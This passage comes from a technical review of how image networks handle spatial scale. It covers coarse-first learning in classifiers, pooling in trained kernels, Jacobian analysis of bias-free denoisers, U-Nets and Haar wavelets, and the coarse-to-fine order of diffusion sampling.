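They found a similar pattern in a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where zebras and hummingbirds stood out early. Zebra photographs have unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird photographs have unusually low energy at nearly all frequencies. The hummingbird result is less convincing because it is based on the share of hummingbirds that the network recognised in filtered images. Filtering lowers the energy of every image, so a network that labelled most low-energy images as hummingbirds would score well.

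### Following accuracy on filtered images

The most direct way to measure whether a network learns coarse structure first is to test it on filtered photographs partway through training. *EfficientTrain* (2022) did this with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, trained on unfiltered ImageNet images. It used two filters, set so that the fully trained network would be equally accurate on photographs passed through either one.

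| Epoch | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on low-pass images | 46.9% | 58.8% | 63.1% | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy on high-pass images | 23.9% | 43.5% | 53.5% | 64.3% | 71.3% |

Early in training, removing the high frequencies from the test images did not reduce accuracy. By the end, it lowered accuracy by nine points from the 80.3% the network reached on unfiltered images. Fine detail could also be introduced late in training. A transformer that saw only low-pass images for the first 225 of its 300 epochs, and unfiltered images after that, finished at 80.2%.

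In contrast, the more recent *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found that a network relied on coarse image structure no more early in training than late, even though classifiers learn broad categories first. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet came within 5% of its final accuracy on seven groups of related classes after 25 epochs, but needed 109 for seven random groups. The researchers tested whether this was because coarse structure is enough to tell an animal from a tool, while telling two breeds of dog apart takes detail. They blurred the test images by varying amounts at epochs 10 and 195, and compared accuracy with that on unblurred images at the same epoch. The network depended on low frequencies no more at epoch 10 than at epoch 195, for broad or narrow categories.

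The ResNet results are compatible if the coarse-first order appears only very early in training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the 20 epochs in which Lin and colleagues saw the peak move amount to a million images. One epoch of ImageNet is more than that, so the shift could have ended long before epoch 10. This is only a possibility, because networks differ in how fast they learn, but it would be easy to test by saving the ImageNet network every few hundred steps during the first two epochs and running the blurring test on each copy.

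The transformer results are harder to reconcile. *Hypernym Bias* also tested a transformer, ViT-B/16, and found that it depended no more on low frequencies at epoch 5 than at epoch 140, whereas DeiT-Small in the other study still showed a clear difference at epoch 20. The two studies used different filters and training recipes, and either could explain the disagreement.

The training images affect which spatial scales a network handles well. Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, trained 80 networks to sort photographs into 20 kinds of scene, applying one of four fixed transformations to each network's photographs. One left them nearly intact, and one blurred them evenly, halving amplitudes at about 14 cycles per image. The other two imitated human vision by keeping the centre sharp and either blurring the surroundings or scrambling them into texture.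 Networks trained on nearly intact or texture-scrambled images did relatively well on high-pass images, and those trained with either kind of blur did better on low-pass ones.

Deza and Konkle measured this at six points in training, from before the first epoch to the last, and report that the differences between the four systems persisted throughout. They compared networks at the same stage of training, so the results are better evidence of how the images influence the networks than of which frequency band a network learns first. The networks with blurred surroundings also developed some fine Gabor-like kernels in their first layer despite their overall bias toward low-pass images, so later layers must have given those kernels little weight.

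Results from trained networks are consistent with this. Godfrey and colleagues found that sensitivity follows the frequency spectrum of the training images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), CIFAR-10 networks relied on broad shapes and blobs when trained on unfiltered images, but on fine structure when the training images lacked the lowest frequencies. Coarse-first learning, where it occurs, is probably a consequence of what photographs contain rather than a fixed bias of convolutional networks.

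### How networks learn to pool over space

Training also strengthens the fine-to-coarse order across layers. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) compared the kernels of VGG-11 before and after training by splitting each 3 × 3 kernel into nine patterns, ordered from low to high frequency. Before training, all nine were about equally strong. Low frequencies dominated in layers 2 to 6 after training on CIFAR-10, and in every layer but the first after training on ImageNet.

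A kernel with nine equal weights computes a local average, so these layers had partly become pooling layers, though the design didn't require it. This is evidence against the claim that kernels beyond the first layer are mainly band-pass filters, at least in VGG-11. It is also consistent with the many blur kernels found in ConvNeXt.

To see what such averaging achieves, Tomasini and colleagues designed a task with two bright pixels on an empty background. The network must determine whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold, regardless of their position. In one dimension, two layers with kernel (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) turn a single bright pixel into the profile (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)/9. Two adjacent pixels give (1, 3, 5, 5, 3, 1)/9, with a peak of 5/9, while two pixels four apart give a peak of only 3/9. A later unit with a threshold between 3/9 and 4/9 can therefore separate distances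 of one or two pixels from longer ones, wherever the pair is.

The same averaging makes the network less sensitive to small movements. When a single bright pixel shifts by one place, the squared change in the layer's output divided by the squared size of that output is 2 for the raw image, 0.67 after one layer and 0.32 after two. Tomasini and colleagues derive that, for an effective receptive field of width $A$, this sensitivity falls as $1/A^2$ in layers with a stride of 1 and as $1/A$ when the stride equals the kernel width. Trained networks followed these predictions through most of their layers. In untrained networks, sensitivity stayed constant with depth, so wider receptive fields alone do not produce the effect.

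Pooling can make a network more sensitive to noise, even though averaging normally cancels noise. The first ReLU removes the negative half of the noise, and what remains has a positive average that later layers add up instead of cancelling. Sensitivity to white noise therefore grows in proportion to $A$. Among real networks trained on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones also tend to be less sensitive to small deformations but more sensitive to noise.

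In networks trained on photographs, averaging over positions is only part of the reason that sensitivity to deformation relative to noise falls with depth. The networks also learn to combine channels, for example by adding the outputs of two kernels that detect the same feature at different angles. When Tomasini and colleagues shuffled the connections between channels but left every kernel intact, the sensitivity still fell with depth, but by less. Shuffling made almost no difference in the two-pixel task.

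In this process, later layers lose the exact position of a feature, but they can still keep information about fine detail. In the two-pixel task, the network discards the pixels' positions but keeps the distance between them, even when that distance is a single pixel. Similarly, a map of where an image has fur varies slowly across the image, but it depends on fine detail that the coarse level of a pyramid would have blurred away.

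## Denoisers and image generators examined as locally linear filters

Networks that output images allow a more direct test than classifiers do. A denoiser takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one. Its input and output have the same pixel grid, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each input pixel contributed to each output pixel.

### One matrix per image

For any given image, each ReLU either passes its input or replaces it with zero. Once those choices are fixed, everything else in the network is linear. Let $W_1, \dots, W_L$ be the convolutional layers and $M_1, \dots, M_{L-1}$ the masks of ones and zeros that the ReLUs apply. If no layer has a bias (the learned constant added to each channel), the output for a noisy image $y$ is

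$$f(y) = W_L M_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots M_1 W_1\, y = J(y)\, y .$$

$J(y)$ is a single matrix with one row and one column per pixel, and each row is the filter that the network applies at one pixel. Small changes to the image normally don't change the masks, so $J(y)$ is also the network's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives). Multiplying the image by a positive constant doesn't change the masks either, so $J$ depends on the pattern in the image but not on its contrast.

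A network for two pixels shows how this works. Let $m$ be the pixels' average and $d$ half their difference, which are their Haar coefficients. The network outputs $m + g$ and $m - g$, where

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - m/4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-d - m/4).$$

For positive $m$, this sets the difference to zero if it is smaller than a quarter of the average, and otherwise shrinks it by that amount.

| Input | Output | Filter at first pixel | Filter at second pixel |
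|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 7) | (8, 8) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (12, 4) | (10, 6) | (0.875, −0.125) | (0.125, 1.125) |

The same weights blur a faint difference and largely preserve a strong one.

Wavelet shrinkage, the leading approach to denoising in the 1990s, works in much the same way. It computes the wavelet coefficients of the noisy image, shrinks or removes the small ones, which are mostly noise, and transforms back. The classical version subtracts a fixed threshold, which a network without biases can't do. Such a network has to derive the threshold from the image, as the example does with $m/4$.

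To compare a real network with wavelet shrinkage, one needs the patterns along which it shrinks. $J$ turns each of its right singular vectors into a multiple of the matching left singular vector. If $J$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, the two sets are the same perpendicular patterns $e_k$, and

$$f(y) = \lambda_1 (e_1 \cdot y)\, e_1 + \lambda_2 (e_2 \cdot y)\, e_2 + \dots,$$

where the factors $\lambda_k$ and the patterns all depend on the image. The network measures how much of each pattern the image contains, multiplies that amount by $\lambda_k$ and adds the patterns back together. In wavelet shrinkage the $e_k$ are wavelets, chosen in advance. If the clean image has coefficient $c_k$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal factor is

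$$\lambda_k = \frac{c_k^2}{c_k^2 + \sigma^2},$$

which is 0.94 for a coefficient four times the noise, 0.5 for one equal to it and 0.2 for one half as large.

### Filters that widen with the noise

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, applied this analysis to several denoisers, including one with 20 layers of 3 × 3 kernels and no downsampling. Removing the biases also let a network trained on noise of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255 work well at 90, where its counterpart with biases failed. Scaling an image's contrast doesn't change the bias-free network's Jacobian, so denoising an image with noise of 90 is equivalent to denoising it at a ninth of the contrast with noise of 10.

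The filters in the rows of $J$ averaged over nearby pixels and adapted to the image. They spread out in smooth regions and stayed on one side of nearby edges. They covered larger areas as the noise increased.

The widening has a simple explanation. The best denoiser that applies one fixed filter everywhere is the Wiener filter. When power falls with frequency as $C/f^{\alpha}$, it multiplies each frequency by

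$$W(f) = \frac{C}{C + \sigma^2 f^{\alpha}},$$

a formula that *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses to show that such filters are local. The factor drops to one half at $f = (C/\sigma^2)^{1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, doubling the noise halves this frequency and so roughly doubles the width of the filter. Any good denoiser of photographs should therefore widen its filters as noise grows, whether or not it contains anything like a pyramid.

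The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the Wiener filter computed from a dataset already shows which pixels trained networks are sensitive to. These sensitivities are local for natural images but spread out for aligned faces, and imperceptible edits to the training images can change them. The survey also describes work by Kamb and Ganguli that instead derives locality from convolution. Their closed-form model predicts the outputs of trained convolutional generators well once they calibrate how its local region changes with the noise. Both accounts probably hold for convolutional networks, but only the data-based account explains why the width of the sensitive region follows the image spectrum.

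Wiener filters are a rough approximation, though. Because they are fixed, they blur across edges instead of stopping at them. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) reports that images generated with them are over-saturated, and *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) adds that real images have dependencies over longer distances than their power spectrum implies.

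Mohan and colleagues also examined the singular vectors of $J$ for ten photographs. Most singular values were close to zero, and the left and right vectors of the rest nearly matched, so the network was roughly projecting each image onto a small set of patterns. They measured the size of this set by $d$, the sum of squared singular values, which could be as high as 1,600 for a 40 × 40 pixel image. As the noise level $\sigma$ rose, $d$ fell roughly as $1/\sigma$. The noise that gets through has energy $\sigma^2 d$, so doubling $\sigma$ only doubles the squared error, whereas with a fixed set of patterns it would quadruple. The sets were also nested, since more than 95% of the patterns kept at high noise lay within the set kept at low noise.

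These results do not distinguish the network from wavelet shrinkage. Wavelet shrinkage also keeps fewer patterns as noise grows, and its squared error is roughly proportional to $\sigma$ on images made of smooth regions with sharp edges.

### Patterns that follow the contours of one image

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained denoisers on 100,000 small photographs of faces and computed the eigenvectors of the Jacobian $J$ for new noisy faces. The eigenvectors were waves that ran along each face's contours and across its smooth areas. Those with smaller eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ had higher frequencies, so the network suppressed fine oscillations most. The researchers call these eigenvectors a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

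Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces generated nearly identical new faces from the same starting noise, so they had not simply memorised their training images.

To test whether the adaptive basis improves denoising, they used synthetic images in which smooth regions meet at smooth contours. A number $\alpha$ describes how smooth both are. For these images, the squared error of the best possible denoiser falls as

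$$(\sigma^2)^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)} .$$

An ordinary wavelet basis needs a separate coefficient for each short stretch of a contour, which limits its exponent to 1/2 however smooth the contour is. For $\alpha = 4$, reducing the noise variance 100-fold cuts the best possible error about 40-fold, but cuts the error of wavelet shrinkage only 10-fold. The trained networks closely matched the best exponents, which is strong evidence that they do something fixed wavelet shrinkage cannot, at least on these images. Bandlets, a family of hand-designed patterns that bend along contours, can also reach the optimum.

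Like a wavelet transform, the adaptive basis describes the image with a few large coefficients, suppresses small ones and tends to remove fine patterns before coarse ones. But a wavelet transform applies the same patterns to every image, so one knows in advance which coefficients belong to each band. The network's patterns change with the image, and even with the noise. A single pattern can follow a whole contour, smooth along its length and sharp across it, so it has no single scale. Mohan and colleagues warn that the analysis is very local, since a small change to the image can switch some ReLUs on or off and give a different matrix.

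The Jacobian, like accuracy on filtered images, describes only how the output depends on the input, so it can't show whether frequency bands occupy separate channels inside the network.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that the waves in the eigenvectors of $J$ come from convolution and that the ReLUs adapt their shape to the image, but they do not prove it. If every ReLU passed its input unchanged, $J$ would be an ordinary convolution, and its eigenvectors would be plain waves (ignoring the edges of the image), as in Hadji and Wildes's argument.

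They tested the network's own contribution with images of a single disk that varied in position, size and the brightness of disk and background. These images vary in only five ways, so at low noise the best denoiser keeps five patterns and discards everything else. The network kept those five, but it also kept extra waves along the disk's edge and in the background, which let noise through. Its bias toward waves therefore persists even where it makes denoising worse. In a second test, they shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way. This destroyed the relation between neighbouring pixels, and the network denoised the shuffled faces much worse than ordinary ones.

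*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) examines untrained networks, averaging over random weights. Convolutional generators already have some of their preference for harmonic patterns at this stage, although the contours have to come from the image. Untrained transformers do not appear to favour harmonic patterns.

### U-Nets and Haar wavelets

Many denoisers and image generators are U-Nets, which have a more obvious multi-scale structure. A U-Net's encoder processes the image and repeatedly halves its resolution, and its decoder then doubles the resolution step by step. Skip connections copy each encoder map directly to the decoder stage of the same size, so fine detail does not have to pass through the smallest maps.

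Williams, Falck and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for U-Net Design and Analysis*, express this as a recursion. If $v$ is the map that enters at resolution $i$,

$$U_i(v) = D_i\big(U_{i-1}(P\,E_i v),\; E_i v\big).$$

The encoder block $E_i$ transforms the map, $P$ shrinks it, and a smaller U-Net nested inside this one processes the result. The decoder block $D_i$ combines the smaller U-Net's output with the copy from the skip connection.

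When $P$ is average pooling, it is equivalent to keeping the coarse Haar wavelet coefficients and dropping the finest ones, as Falck, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Multi-Resolution Framework for U-Nets with Applications to Hierarchical VAEs*. They conclude that U-Nets with average pooling implicitly learn a Haar representation of the data.

That conclusion is too strong for ordinary U-Nets. If an encoder leaves the signal (9, 7, 3, 5) unchanged, average pooling gives (8, 4), the coarse part of the Haar transform. But the skip connection carries the whole signal rather than only the differences 1 and −1, so the decoder receives the coarse part twice. This is closer to a Gaussian pyramid, and the decoder would have to learn to subtract the coarse part. The theorem about what the smallest stage discards applies only to U-Nets without skip connections. A learned encoder also transforms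 the image before pooling, so pooling averages feature maps rather than brightness.

The architecture therefore imposes a series of resolutions, while training determines what the maps at each resolution contain. Williams and colleagues tested how much the learned encoder matters by replacing it with a fixed Haar transform and adding the parameters this saved to the decoder. The change reduced the error in predicting fluid flow from 0.0057 to 0.0040, a clear improvement. The standard overlap score for finding lesions in brain scans rose from 0.807 to 0.835, but the three runs varied by more than that. For generating images, the fixed encoder was competitive but worse than a learned one. Haar averages are evidently a good enough encoder for some tasks when the decoder does all the learning.

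Average pooling also suits denoising. Averaging a two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise but barely changes coarse structure. A denoiser can therefore recover the coarse structure from small, relatively clean maps and use it to help estimate the noisier detail.

### A denoiser with the pyramid built in

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) imposes much more of the classical structure. The network starts with 22 fixed Gabor filters per colour. At each downsampling step, it splits its maps, as a Laplacian pyramid does, into a blurred copy and the difference between the original and that copy. The blurred copy goes down to the next level, and only the difference goes through the skip connection, after three extra blocks of layers.

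With 0.82 million weights, the network roughly matches or beats older denoisers of similar size and comes within 2 decibels of models with 12 to 32 million. But Markou reports no results for a version without the pyramid or the Gabor filters, so the results show only that these constraints are compatible with good denoising. Because a learned layer mixes the Gabor responses before the first split, the pyramid divides feature maps by scale rather than the image, and its fine band may contain more than the image's fine detail.

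For the Jacobian $J$ of Markou's network, the size of $J - J^T$ relative to the size of $J$ was 0.93. This ratio is 0 for a symmetric matrix and about 1.41 for a large matrix of independent random numbers. For the small example above, it is 0.25 when the input is (12, 4). The best possible denoiser has a symmetric Jacobian, and Mohan and colleagues found theirs approximately symmetric. Markou's network denoises well, but its Jacobian is far from symmetric. The Jacobian's left and right singular vectors must therefore differ, so the network can't be described as shrinking noise along a single set of patterns. Anyone who uses eigenvectors to study a new denoiser should measure the symmetry first.

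### What the innermost block contains

Since the Jacobian leaves the inside of the network open, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, looked at the activations themselves. They trained a U-Net to denoise 64-pixel ImageNet photographs, without labels, and averaged each channel over position. To measure how many of a block's $n$ channels an image uses, they computed

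$$\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i a_i^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the average activation of channel $i$. If 100 of 512 channels are equally active and the rest are silent, the value is 0.2.

Activity became less sparse within the encoder blocks and much sparser in the middle block, where a typical image used the equivalent of 100 to 150 of the 512 channels. The averages in the middle block also changed least with the noise level. The researchers think the network begins to remove noise in this block by silencing channels that mostly carry noise. Wavelet shrinkage similarly sets most coefficients to zero.

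Some channels responded to only a few images, such as those with periodic lattices, dog faces or a bird on a branch. Others responded to most images and to a wide range of frequencies and orientations. The channels therefore look nothing like wavelet bands, which counts against the idea that each one holds a single band, at least in this block.

The middle block also holds more than a coarse copy of the image. Its maps are eight pixels wide, and a photograph blurred to that size would lose most of its texture. To see what the block retains, the researchers generated new images with the same 512 averages as a chosen photograph. The new images shared the photograph's overall layout, textures and small details, although the details often moved. Averaging should have erased the layout too, but padding reveals position, which is also what misled Graziani and colleagues' probe for image size.

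When the researchers grouped photographs by their 512 averages, the photographs in each group shared a general appearance more than an object class. Dogs, for instance, fell into groups by pose rather than breed. The smallest maps in a U-Net thus seem to record which patterns are present, including fine ones, but little about exactly where they are.

### The same Jacobian from a different network

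In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) show how patterns along contours can arise from parts that are easy to inspect. Their model extends sparse coding, which describes an image as a sum of a few small patterns. After training on natural scenes, the patterns in the model's dictionary $\Phi$ resemble Gabor filters. A learned matrix $M$ also lets each unit excite or inhibit others, and it mostly links units whose preferred edges lie along a common line.

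The model updates its units repeatedly until they settle. If $A$ is the set of units still active at that point, its equations reduce to

$$J = \Phi_A \left(\Phi_A^T \Phi_A + \sigma^2\gamma\, M_{AA}\right)^{-1} \Phi_A^T ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned function of the noise level. Without $M$, this is a projection onto the active Gabor patterns, so each edge fragment counts separately. $M$ couples the fragments, and the coupling can only pass through active units, which lie mostly on contours. The eigenvectors become waves along whole contours. (The series that Yun and colleagues print for the inverse replaces $I - \eta W$ with $\eta W$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $W$ the matrix in brackets. This reverses the sign of the first lateral effects, but the formula above doesn't depend on it.)

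For both this model and a U-Net, the leading eigenvectors oscillated along contours. The two models had a similar number of weights and removed noise about equally well. The eigenvectors were compared by eye, without a score for how closely they matched.

On faces, over 30% of the sparse coding model's units had almost no connection to the pixels. Disabling these units greatly reduced performance at high noise. Without them, the eigenvectors still followed contours but no longer coordinated distant parts of the face, such as the two eyes. Long-range structure can therefore depend on units that would look empty to someone searching for image filters.

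Yun and colleagues suggest that U-Nets perform similar computations internally. That may be true, but the Jacobian can't establish it. Their result shows that a deep network that shrinks and enlarges its maps can have very similar eigenvectors to a single recurrent layer that does neither, so contour-following waves are not evidence of an internal pyramid.

### Why diffusion models settle coarse structure first

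A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and using a denoiser to remove it in many small steps. Broad layout appears in the early steps and fine detail in the last ones. This coarse-to-fine order describes the steps of generation, not the network's layers or the course of training.

To train the denoiser, researchers add noise to real images in the opposite direction. At step $t$ they keep a fraction $\bar\alpha_t$ of the image's power and add white noise of variance $1 - \bar\alpha_t$. If the images have power $C_f$ at frequency $f$, the ratio of signal to noise is

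$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(f) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t\, C_f}{1 - \bar\alpha_t}.$$

White noise has equal power at every frequency, but photographs have far less power at high frequencies, so adding noise hides fine detail first. Generation reverses this, so coarse structure appears first. When an image's power $C_f$ falls as $1/f^2$, halving the noise's standard deviation relative to the image reveals about another octave. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives exponents between 2 and 3 for natural images, and at 3 each halving reveals about two thirds of an octave.

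Trained models behave as this predicts. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) compares a model's intermediate predictions with its finished image, one frequency band at a time, and finds that low frequencies settle early and high frequencies settle only at the very end. In *Spectrum Matching* (2026), a trained model improves on a blank guess mostly at low frequencies.

The argument depends only on the spectra of the data and the noise, not on any property of convolutional networks, so changing the noise should change the coarse-to-fine order. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) also argues this and proposes noise with the same spectrum as the images. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, using noise scaled to give every frequency the same signal-to-noise ratio at each step. The usual order disappeared, but image quality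 on standard benchmarks was about the same, so coarse-to-fine generation is evidently not necessary for good images.

The standard diffusion process can harm fine detail because it destroys high frequencies in fewer steps. Each reverse step then has to restore more of them at once, which makes the usual Gaussian approximation to that step less accurate. In images from the standard model, the high frequencies differed enough from those in real images that a simple classifier could detect the fakes from two summary statistics. The same classifier did poorly on images from a model whose noise affected all frequencies equally.
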